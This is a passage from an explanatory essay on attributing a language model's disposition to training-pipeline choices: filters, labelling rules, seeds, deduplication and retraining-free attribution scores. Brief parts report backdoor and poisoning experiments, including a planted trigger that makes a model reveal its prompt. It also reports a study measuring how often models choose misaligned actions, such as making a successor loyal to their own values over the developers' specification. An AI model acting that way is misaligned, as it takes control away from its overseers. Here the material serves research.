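Now suppose that either change alone gives 40%, and so do both together. If both are in place, removing only the filter or only the labelling rule has no effect. Someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they raised the rate by 30 points. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their usual example is two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, where either rock alone would have broken it.

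The table compares this case with the previous one and with a case in which the effects simply add up:

| Case | Neither | Filter only | Rule only | Both | Effect of removing each | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 10% | 12% | 14% | 40% | 26 and 28 | 14 and 16 | +24 |
| Either is enough | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 and 0 | 15 and 15 | −30 |
| Effects add up | 10% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 | 0 |

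Shapley values show that the filter and the rule both had something to do with the increase, but they are 15 and 15 whether the effects add up or either change is enough on its own. Removing the filter would lower the rate to 25% if the effects add up, and would not change it if either is enough. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the same point for two identical models that are worth 1 each on their own and 1 together, where both receive positive credit even though each is redundant.

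Overdetermination is probably common in training data, because the web is repetitive. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes a simple case where $m$ examples all provide the same information, worth $\rho$ in total. For $m \geq 2$, removing any single example has no effect, but each example's Shapley value is $\rho/m$. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) points out that if royalties depended on the effect of removal, two copyright owners with nearly identical works might both receive almost nothing, even if the model relied heavily on those works.

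Experiments on real training data are consistent with this. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes adding or removing documents relevant to a fact and then retraining. Removing them tended to suppress learning of the fact but did not always prevent it, possibly because other documents taught the same fact.

The company whose chatbot sided with landlords could have made this mistake. Removing its filter made no difference to the chatbot, but the filter and the labelling instruction might each have been enough to make it side with landlords. Withdrawing the instruction from both models showed that the filter was not enough by itself, because the filtered model stopped siding with landlords.

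### Factorial retraining

That company eventually trained a model for every combination of its two decisions, which is a full factorial experiment. In such an experiment, a decision's main effect is its average effect over all settings of the other decisions. In the lawyer example, the filter's main effect is the average of 2 and 26, or 14. With two decisions, the main effect always equals the Shapley value, but with three or more they can differ because they weight the combinations differently.

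A main effect can therefore differ from the effect of adding a change to the old pipeline or removing it from the new one. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of a century of factorial designs, finds the same ambiguity in medicine and recommends that researchers state which effect they want to estimate before they start.

Testing every combination of decisions is expensive because each extra yes-or-no decision doubles the number of models to train. Ten decisions need 1,024 models. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reduces the expense by testing five changes to a small language model with only 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each trained twice. The changes were to the model's architecture and optimiser, and the study measured prediction loss rather than a disposition, but the same design would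 work for a data pipeline.

The 16 combinations are balanced, so each change is on in eight of them, and every other change is on in four of those eight. However, some effects are aliased, meaning they can't be told apart. The estimated interaction between any two changes is the sum of their own interaction and the three-way interaction of the remaining three. Repeating the runs makes the estimate of this sum more precise but cannot separate the two interactions.

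The gains were mostly additive. The largest interaction was between Muon, an optimiser, and a design that replaces most of the attention layers. If three-way interactions are negligible, Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without those replacements and by 0.038 with them. Another of Sengupta's changes, a gate on the attention layers, lowered the loss by 0.019 when it was the only change but had no clear effect on average across the tested combinations.

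Evidence about training data is also encouraging. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run, replacing 1.8% of the data in total. One added texts about invented entities, and another planted a trigger that made the model reveal its prompt. They call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are run.

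To test this, they took a partly trained model, continued training it on a mix in which about 1% of the data was for one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, then included the data for all the experiments at once. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another's outcome.

These experiments mostly had different targets, however, whereas pipeline decisions that affect one disposition all have the same target. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care in this situation, and also when an experiment changes much of the data, as a pretraining filter usually does. Their own benchmark test shows why, since training a model on the answers to one science test, ARC-Easy, raised its accuracy on another, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 percentage points.

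Neither study gives much reason to assume that a filter and a labelling rule have additive effects on the same disposition. The effects might be additive, but testing this would require training the fourth model.

### Random seeds

Two runs of the same pipeline produce different models. A number called the random seed determines choices such as the order of the data and the starting values of some parameters. Changing the seed can affect the result more than the decision under study does.

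Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no improvement in accuracy, and built five more training sets to try to fix this. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had measured.

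They calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect, but they could not afford either.

The model's tendency to reason in Greek was much more stable. The untouched models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, but after fine-tuning, typical reasoning was entirely in Greek with all three seeds. So the noise in one measure can't be used to estimate the noise in another. Harmfulness seems to be among the noisier dispositions. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same data with five seeds, its rate of fulfilling harmful requests after four passes through the data ranged from 73% to 82%. Some of that spread comes from randomness in how the model picks its words.

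Interactions are especially hard to measure because they combine the noise of four models. Suppose each rate in the lawyer example comes from a single run, and rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two runs has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.7 points, so the filter's 2-point effect on the old pipeline would be too small to detect. The interaction has a standard error of 8 points, so an interaction of 24 points could probably be detected, but one of 10 could not.

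Averaging over repeated runs with different seeds shows what a pipeline tends to produce, but users complain about one released model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* raises this problem for Shapley values based on retraining, which cannot assess contributions to a specific trained model. If part of a chatbot's habit is due to its random seed, decisions in the pipeline cannot fully explain it.

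### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis after many of their field's findings failed to replicate. They list the defensible choices at each step of an analysis and run every combination, instead of reporting only one. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) brought the method to machine learning in *One Model Many Scores*, using a model that predicts which people on low incomes in the United States have public health insurance.

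They considered nine decisions, including which variables and racial groups to leave out, how to group ages and incomes, and which type of model to use. The options gave 61,440 combinations, or "universes", and they trained and scored a model for each. They measured unfairness as the gap between racial groups in either the rate of correct positive predictions or the rate of false alarms, whichever gap was larger. This measure ranged from 0 to 1 across the universes, the widest range possible.

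To find out which decisions mattered, Simson and colleagues divided the variance of this score among the decisions and their interactions. The lawyer example shows how this works. The four rates average 19%, and their variance around that average is

$$V = V_{\text{filter}} + V_{\text{rule}} + V_{\text{interaction}} = 49 + 64 + 36 = 149.$$

The filter accounts for 33% of the variance, the labelling rule for 43% and the interaction for 24%. The shares sum to 100% even though the effects are not additive, because the interaction has its own share.

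In the insurance study, the most important decision was how to balance the groups when splitting the data into training and test sets, which accounted for 37.5% of the variance. The cutoff for turning a predicted score into a yes or no accounted for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for 31.3%. No other decision or interaction reached 1%. The strictest cutoff gave the least fair models with one way of splitting the data, but the fairest on average with the others. A study that varied only the cutoff could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on how the data was split.

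Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five seeds and got very similar results. A random 1% of the universes, about 600 models, was enough to identify the important decisions. The variance shares estimated from this sample had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full analysis, although the ranking of the minor decisions was much less reliable. Sampling therefore makes the method more practical for small models, but 600 pretraining runs are still far too many for a large language model.

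Variance shares have two other drawbacks for tracing a disposition. They have no sign, so an interaction in which each change needs the other looks much the same as one in which either is enough. In the overdetermined version of the lawyer example, the filter, the rule and the interaction each account for a third of the variance. Variance shares also describe the whole range of pipelines in the study, so a decision with a large share may have had no effect in the pipeline a company used.

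The choice of measurement can matter as much as the pipeline. Simson and colleagues scored each trained model in 28 ways, changing only how they grouped people and which people they included in the test. For 94.5% of the models, the unfairness score varied by at least 0.9.

### Estimating the effect of a phase without retraining

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to estimate a stage effect from a record of the original training run, called the Accountability Attribution Score (AA-Score). A stage here is a phase of training, meaning a set of model updates.

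The method starts from the update rule. At step $k$, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient $G_k$, the direction in which the model's loss rises fastest. It uses this to update a velocity $v$, which carries over part of the previous steps' movement, and then moves the parameters $\theta$:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + G_k + \lambda\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1}.$$

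Here $\mu$ is the fraction of the old velocity to keep, $\lambda$ controls weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Suppose the program had skipped step $t$. Right afterwards, the difference between the real run and the imagined one would be exactly the change that step $t$ made:

$$w_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix}\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\\ v_{t+1}-v_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

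The later steps then enlarge or shrink this difference, because the gradients depend on where the parameters are. To estimate by how much, Zhang and colleagues multiply the difference by a matrix for each later step:

$$w_{k+1} \approx M_k w_k, \qquad M_k = \begin{pmatrix} I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I\\ H_k+\lambda I & \mu I\end{pmatrix}.$$

$H_k$ is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each component of the gradient changes with each parameter. With a single parameter and no momentum or weight decay, the matrix reduces to the number $1-\eta H$. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $H$ is 2, each later step multiplies the difference by 0.8, and about 1% of it remains after 20 steps. If $H$ is −2 instead, the factor is 1.2, and the difference grows 38-fold over the same 20 steps.

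Once the difference has reached the final step $K$, its parameter part, $E_t$, is an estimate of how far step $t$ moved the finished model. The last task is to convert this into behaviour. If $\gamma(x,\theta)$ measures behaviour on a test example $x$, the effect of the step is approximately

$$\hat\tau_t = \nabla_\theta\gamma(x,\theta_K)^\top E_t,$$

and the AA-Score of a phase $S$ is the sum over its steps, $\hat\tau_S = \sum_{t\in S}\hat\tau_t$. In the experiments, $\gamma$ is the log-probability that the model gives to a label. Since $E_t$ does not depend on the test example, one calculation serves for any number of questions about the model.

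Because the AA-Score sums over training steps, it again assumes that effects add up, so the score of two phases together is always the sum of their separate scores. If the filter and labelling rule were phases of training and each needed the other, the true effects of removing one, the other or both would be 26, 28 and 30 points. If either were enough, the effects would be 0, 0 and 30 points. No additive score can match either set of effects.

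Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

$$\text{error} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,C D^2 \exp(2\eta\Lambda n).$$

$D$ is the total size of the changes that the phase's steps made, $\eta$ is the highest learning rate, $\Lambda$ measures how unstable training is, and $n$ is the number of steps from the start of the phase to the end of training. $C$ depends on how sharply the loss and the measured behaviour curve. If $\eta\Lambda$ were 0.001, the exponential factor would be about 7 for a phase that starts 1,000 steps before the end, and nearly 500 million for one that starts 10,000 steps before it. The real error may be far smaller than this worst case, but so large a limit doesn't show that it is small. Pretraining has the weakest guarantee because it comes first and is very long.

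### How well the AA-Score matches retraining

To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three phases, then retrained them with one phase skipped. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the phases used upright digits, digits rotated by 45 degrees and digits rotated by 90. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. On CivilComments, a language model learned to detect toxic comments, with comments that mention Christian, black and male identities in successive phases. The X-ray phases used images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam to detect enlarged hearts. The table gives the correlation, across test examples, between the AA-Score and the effect found by retraining:

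| Data | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.948 |
| CelebA | 0.552 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| CivilComments | 0.858 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| X-rays | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.741 |

The MNIST average was 0.946, including two further tests, one with a single inserted digit and one with mislabelled batches. On the other three datasets, the AA-Score did better than an adapted version of an earlier method in eight of nine comparisons. The CelebA results fit the expectation that late phases are easier to estimate, but in the X-ray results the last phase has the lowest correlation.

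These are good results, but a high correlation shows only that the score can be used to identify which test examples a given phase affected most. An estimate that was always ten times too large would also correlate perfectly with the true effect. To conclude that fine-tuning contributed more than pretraining, an investigator has to compare the sizes of their effects, which requires estimates on the right scale for each phase.

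Another experiment compared phases more directly. Models trained to detect toxicity may also learn to respond to mentions of religion, and models trained to recognise blonde hair may learn to respond to gender. Zhang and colleagues divided each training run into ten phases and scored each phase for its effect on this unwanted association. On CelebA, skipping the two highest-scoring phases lowered the log-probability of the unwanted label by 0.113, while skipping the lowest-scoring phase raised it by 0.086. The pattern was the same on CivilComments, so the scores at least distinguished between phases that had opposite effects.

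### Limits on using it for language models

All of these models are small by current standards or have few trainable parameters. With $p$ parameters, each matrix $M_k$ has $2p$ rows and $2p$ columns, which is $4\times10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues can treat each layer separately, which takes much less computation but ignores how a change in one layer affects the others. The largest model in their timing tests had 410 million parameters, of which the fine-tuning method trained only about 788,000. They leave open whether the method will work for large models.

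The calculation also needs gradients and optimiser states from throughout the run, so the company has to plan to save them before training starts. Saving them made full training of small image models about three to six times slower, but added only 10–20% to the time for fine-tuning a small set of extra parameters. A company that kept only a few checkpoints would have to approximate the rest.

The update rule above is also limited to gradient descent with momentum, whereas language models are commonly trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step as well. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact decomposition that covers AdamW. It expresses the final prediction as the untrained model's output plus the contributions of every training example, parameter and step.

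However, these contributions describe the run that took place. Skipping a step would have changed the gradients at all later steps, so a step's contribution to the real run is not its stage effect. As with the worked sum for errors in data, the parts are guaranteed to add up to the whole, so the fact that they do is no evidence that removing one part would change the total by the value of that part.

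Harmful data are hardest to trace when they are spread throughout the dataset. Zhang and colleagues poisoned an image dataset with examples that taught the model to give a chosen label. When they put these examples in separate batches, the AA-Score clearly distinguished the poisoned batches from the clean ones. When they spread the examples evenly, every batch contained both poisoned and clean data, and the score could not single any out. For such cases they suggest scoring individual examples, which influence functions can do.

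A pretraining filter, like evenly spread poison, changes the make-up of every batch. It also has no training steps of its own to skip. Switching it off would restore the documents it dropped, but the record of the run contains no gradients for them because the model never trained on them.

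## Filtering classifiers

Researchers know much more about how filters change data than about how they affect models, because comparing the documents a filter kept with those it dropped takes far less compute than training a second model without the filter.

### How a quality filter works

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to filter a web crawl with a classifier. Developers choose a reference set of text they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, books or answers to questions. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. The developers then train a classifier to tell reference documents from crawled ones, using equal numbers of each. Finally, they score the crawled documents with the classifier and keep a chosen fraction with the highest scores.

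The classifier gets no information about what good writing is, only about which pile each document came from. A perfect classifier of this kind would give document $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{crawl}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{crawl}}$ are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and in the crawl. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose tenants' forum threads make up 1% of the reference set and 4% of the crawl, while landlords' newsletters make up 0.5% of both. The threads score 0.2 and the newsletters 0.5. A filter with its threshold at 0.4 drops the threads and keeps the newsletters, although the reference set contains twice as many threads.

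Some filters aren't classifiers and instead drop any text that contains a word on a list, apply fixed rules about length or repetition, or remove examples that an attribution method has flagged.

### How filtering reweights a corpus

Suppose a group writes 20% of the documents in a crawl, and a filter passes 30% of the group's documents and 60% of everyone else's. Out of 100 documents, 6 of the group's 20 survive and 48 of the other 80. The group's share falls from 20% to 6/54, or 11%.

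In general, a filter multiplies the group's odds by the ratio of the pass rates. If $q$ is the group's share before filtering and $q'$ its share afterwards,

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{p_{\text{others}}}.$$

In the example, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Another filter with the same ratio would halve them again and leave the group with 5.9% of the documents.

Audits often report removal rates instead of pass rates, which can mislead readers about how much a filter changes a group's share of the data. If a group's documents make up 20% of the data, and a filter removes 10% of them and 5% of all others, it removes the group's documents at twice the rate. But the group's share only falls to 19.1%, because 90% of its documents pass, compared with 95% of the others.

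### What filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose writing filters remove, using the pages on which website owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with such a page and ran ten filters on another page picked at random from each site. One filter was a copy of the classifier used to filter GPT-3's training data, whose reference set combined Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed 33% of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth kept 38% of pages by news correspondents and 37% of those by game developers. When the reference set was Wikipedia alone, sopranos and composers were among the occupations whose pages scored highest.

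These quality scores therefore partly measure topic. Survey researchers would call this a validity error, and it is hard to predict whom such an error will disadvantage. The hypothetical filter in the rent control example removed tenants' threads, but these real filters would disproportionately remove estate agents' pages.

Some of the filters in *AboutMe* were meant only to pick out English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues found that this happened because the filters misclassified product and place names as another language, and because some pages really were in more than one language.

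*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used 16 filters to score documents in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and documents in the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average. Average scores do not show how many documents would pass, so the effect on the corpus is unclear.

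The counts in *Data Caricatures* give pass rates for one older filter, the word list used to filter the C4 dataset. Applying the list reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, and the African American Language documents within it from 447,032 to 280,604. The list therefore passed 63% of the African American Language documents, compared with 92% of documents overall.

The weak point is how Deas and colleagues identified African American Language. They used a classifier trained on tweets, and for the test of 16 filters they took only documents that it gave a probability of at least 0.8. When native speakers read C4 documents with scores that high, they found features of African American Language in only 23% to 31% of them. Many of the wrongly selected documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the 16 filters may have been right to give those documents low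 scores.

Filters against harmful text have a different pattern of removals from quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of Common Crawl, linked the people named in them to a database, and applied seven filters. The table combines their figures by gender for four of the filters, and the last column follows from their counts:

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
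|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links as reference | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. They are right about the direction, but the word list lowers women's share by only about 0.3 percentage points, and either quality classifier raises it by more than that. The more serious problem is that harm filters can remove much of what a corpus contains about some women while barely changing women's overall share. Among Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering.

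The same study shows that a quality filter is a poor substitute for a harm filter. The quality classifier that used Reddit links as its reference kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences were about a quarter more common after quality filtering.

Several large image datasets contain only the image-caption pairs that score best on CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a caption matches an image. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this procedure on 12.8 million pairs from a collection called DataComp and kept the top 30%. They then had software guess the gender of the face in about 11,000 images that showed only one. Male faces outnumbered female faces by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards. The male share therefore rose only modestly, from 59% to 62%.

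CLIP filtering had a much larger effect on language. English captions made up 36% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. As a result, English makes up about 57% of the filtered data. CLIP learned from English captions, so a low score for a Thai caption may only mean that CLIP cannot interpret Thai. The filter removes low-scoring pairs whatever the reason for the score, so these errors leave Thai underrepresented.

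*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four harm filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs after its release. Its main set contains 72,659 sentences, each flagged by at least one of the filters. One filter, a word list of sexual terms, flagged 76.8% of the sentences in this set that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. Because the set contains only flagged sentences, these percentages show how often the word list was among the filters that flagged a sentence, not how often filtering would remove a typical sentence about transgender people.

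Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so this percentage is not the filters' error rate.

Two of the three guardrails agreed moderately well with the word list about which sentences to flag. Guardrails matter for tracing because they can produce behaviour that looks like the effect of a training filter. If a chatbot will not discuss sex education, the cause could be a filter that removed the subject from its training data, or a guardrail that blocks the subject even though the model itself can discuss it. Running the model without the guardrail would distinguish the two.

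All of these audits measure the data, not the model, so they do not show that a model trained on fewer estate agents' pages or less African American Language would behave differently.

### Models trained on filtered data

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) trained models for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. According to Stranisci and colleagues, filtering out toxic text made the models produce less unsafe text but lowered their benchmark scores. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text. The same decision therefore changed both a disposition and a capability, presumably because a model that has seen little abuse is less likely to write it and less able to identify it.

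OpenAI found another side effect in 2022, when it removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. A model trained on the filtered images generated more men and fewer women than one trained on the unfiltered images. OpenAI then gave some of the remaining images more weight to bring the mix closer to that of the unfiltered set.

Pollsters weight underrepresented groups in the same way. In the example with 100 documents, the filter kept 6 from the group and 48 others. Counting each of the 6 twice gives 12 out of 60, which restores the group's original 20% share. But the 6 are the documents that scored well, and weighting them does not restore the variety lost with the 14 that the filter removed.

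Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured a disposition closer to a value. They suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from what people write about AI, much of which describes AI going wrong. To test this, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values.

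For the scenarios based on articles, Tice and colleagues also generated documents about AI systems in similar situations, and added these to the training data of some models. They generated none for the scenarios based on textbooks, which therefore test whether the effect generalises. The pretrained models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
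|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Filtered to remove most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% came from adding about 2,800 documents for each scenario. It is only indirect evidence about filtering, because a filter cannot add text that was not in the crawl. But it does show that about 1% of the training data can change a disposition by 36 percentage points. Filters routinely remove far more than 1% of the data, so they could also have large effects if they happened to remove most of the text on some subject.

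The filtered model is direct evidence about filtering, though its filter was a word list, not a classifier. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which Tice and colleagues replaced by repeating other documents. Misaligned choices fell by 14 points on the article scenarios and by 18 on the textbook ones. That is a large effect, but they could train each version only once. The error bars come from varying the wording of the prompts, so they do not measure how much the results would change with another random seed.

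A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, so it is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned. The filtered model also did worse than the unfiltered one on a personality test, giving more answers that indicate traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, and so answered closer to chance.

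A model trained with both the filter and the documents about aligned AI did about as well as the model trained with the documents alone. The filter therefore lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points without the documents and by roughly nothing with them, which looks like an interaction. But this may partly depend on measuring the effect in percentage points rather than odds. Going from 45% to 31% multiplies the odds of a misaligned choice by about 0.55. The same factor would take the rate from 9% to 5%, and two models that far apart could still be described as doing about equally well.

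Some of the effects survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The documents about misaligned AI made the pretrained model slightly worse, but after the same post-training it was better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has been trained on plenty of examples of it. If so, a filter that improves the pretrained model could make the post-trained model worse.

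### Removing bad text or finding good text

A common justification for quality filters is that developers would train on the reference set if it were large enough, and that filtering gives them more text like it. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this idea on models with 350 million parameters. With stricter filtering, the models generally did better on a test of school science questions, but they did not generally get better at predicting the text of the reference set. With two of the reference sets, strict filtering made the models worse at predicting that text than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

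The classifier scores text by the ratio of how common it is in the reference set to how common it is in the crawl. The filter therefore selects for whatever part of the reference set is least like the crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues split one reference set into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions of the highest-scoring part and sharply worsened their predictions of the lowest-scoring part.

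They also tested what would happen if the reference set were large enough to train on. They filtered the crawl with a small reference set and used the top 20% as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on this set answered 50.1% of questions correctly. They then filtered again, using the large set as the reference, and a model trained on the top 1% answered 53.8% correctly.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is about removing bad text, "not only imitating" good text. The paper's title is less cautious and does not fit this experiment very well, because a filter that keeps 1% of a set removes much besides noise. They also say that such filtering should be seen only as a way to match the data better to the tests, which seems closer to what they found.

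The study did not measure dispositions, but its findings affect how to look for their causes. Because the filter's scores depend on the ratio, an investigator who wants to predict which way the model will lean has to read what the filter dropped as well as the reference set. For example, the same reference set could favour landlords when used with one crawl and tenants when used with another.

The results also show that filtering can make a model worse at predicting some kinds of text. Such a model is probably less likely to write in those ways without being asked. Prediction scores do not measure whether it also takes a different side on rent control.

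### Training without a filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filters would still help developers with unlimited computing power. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens. The mildest filter, which required a few common English words, kept half the text, while the strictest, the full pipeline from *DataComp-LM*, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, going through the data many times.

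Most of the filters improved the predictions of the smallest models. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually predicted better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions, even though the test text came from relatively clean datasets. Adding documents with shuffled words even improved some models. Mohri and colleagues think a large enough model can learn to tell bad text from good and keep what it learns from each separate.

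For all of Common Crawl, they project that unfiltered data would overtake one standard set of filters at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is around 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so filters are useful for now. This is compatible with the gains from filtering that Nait Saada and colleagues found, because those models were small and did not train long enough to use up their data.

Mohri and colleagues measured prediction and benchmark scores and did no post-training. But their explanation is that a model can keep two kinds of text separate only if the context shows which kind it is dealing with, which suggests that a filter would still affect dispositions where the context doesn't show this. The model trained with shuffled documents lost its advantage at the first word of a document, where there is no context.

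A short question such as "Should my city introduce rent control?" resembles that case. It doesn't indicate whether a tenant or a landlord will answer, so a pretrained model has to rely on how often each kind of answer appears in its training data. More computing power would make it better at reproducing those proportions. If a filter raises the share of documents opposing rent control from 56% to 62%, as in the earlier worked sum, the share of opposing answers from an ideal predictor of any size should rise by about as much. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and post-training could override the difference.

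Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do harm at any scale. A model trained on enough documents stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. The researchers checked documents related to exam questions in four subjects and found that those supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. That is reassuring for factual subjects like astronomy, but a question about values may have no correct answer, and the crawl may contain plenty of text on both sides. A filter that no longer improved a model's knowledge could still affect which view the model expresses.

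## Deduplication

A filter scores each document on its own, whereas deduplication compares documents and removes copies. Deduplication therefore removes the most text expressing the views that people or machines copy most, regardless of how good the writing is.

### Three ways to find copies

The simplest method is exact matching. A program computes a hash of each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and keeps one document per code. This misses documents that differ by even a comma. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, also looked for exact copies of passages inside documents that otherwise differ. They joined the whole dataset into one long string and sorted its suffixes, the stretches of text from each position to the end. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, so one pass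 through the sorted list finds every repeated passage of at least 50 tokens. In the C4 dataset, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

MinHash finds near-copies. It splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose tenants send their councillors a 100-word form letter, which has 96 such runs. A tenant who changes one word in the middle changes five runs, which leaves 91 shared runs out of 101, a similarity of 0.90. Changing three words far apart lowers the similarity to 81 out of 111, or 0.73.

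Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the program applies a hash function to every run in a document and records only the smallest result. Two documents have the same smallest result with probability $s$, because the smallest value among all their runs is equally likely to come from any run, and the two results agree only if it comes from a shared one. The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into $b$ bands of $r$. It treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on every result in at least one band. A given band matches with probability $s^r$, so the probability of detection is

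$$P = 1-(1-s^r)^b.$$

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 hashes. At a similarity of 0.75, one band matches with probability $0.75^8 \approx 0.10$. All 14 fail with probability $0.90^{14} \approx 0.23$, so the program detects 77% of such pairs. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cutoff but needs 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112:

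| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

Penedo and colleagues also used chains of matches to form clusters. If letters A and B both match letter C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other, and only one of the three is kept. With hundreds of versions of the tenants' letter, nearly all would probably end up in one cluster.

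Semantic deduplication compares meaning instead of wording. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version called SemDeDup. A model turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The program groups similar embeddings into clusters, compares the pairs within each cluster, and treats any pair above a similarity threshold as duplicates. Among duplicates, it keeps the item farthest from the cluster's centre. Two photographs of one object from different angles can count as duplicates, and two people's separately written versions of the same argument can too if the threshold is loose enough. As *D4* (2023) explains, SemDeDup thins out the dense regions of the embedding space, where commonly expressed content sits.

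Current pipelines often combine methods. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes one that first removes near-copies by comparing their wording, then uses embeddings to catch, among other things, pages that the first step missed because they had changed slightly between crawls. *SieveIVF* (2026) comes from a pipeline that uses embeddings to deduplicate training data for Tencent's Hunyuan models.

### How deduplication changes weights

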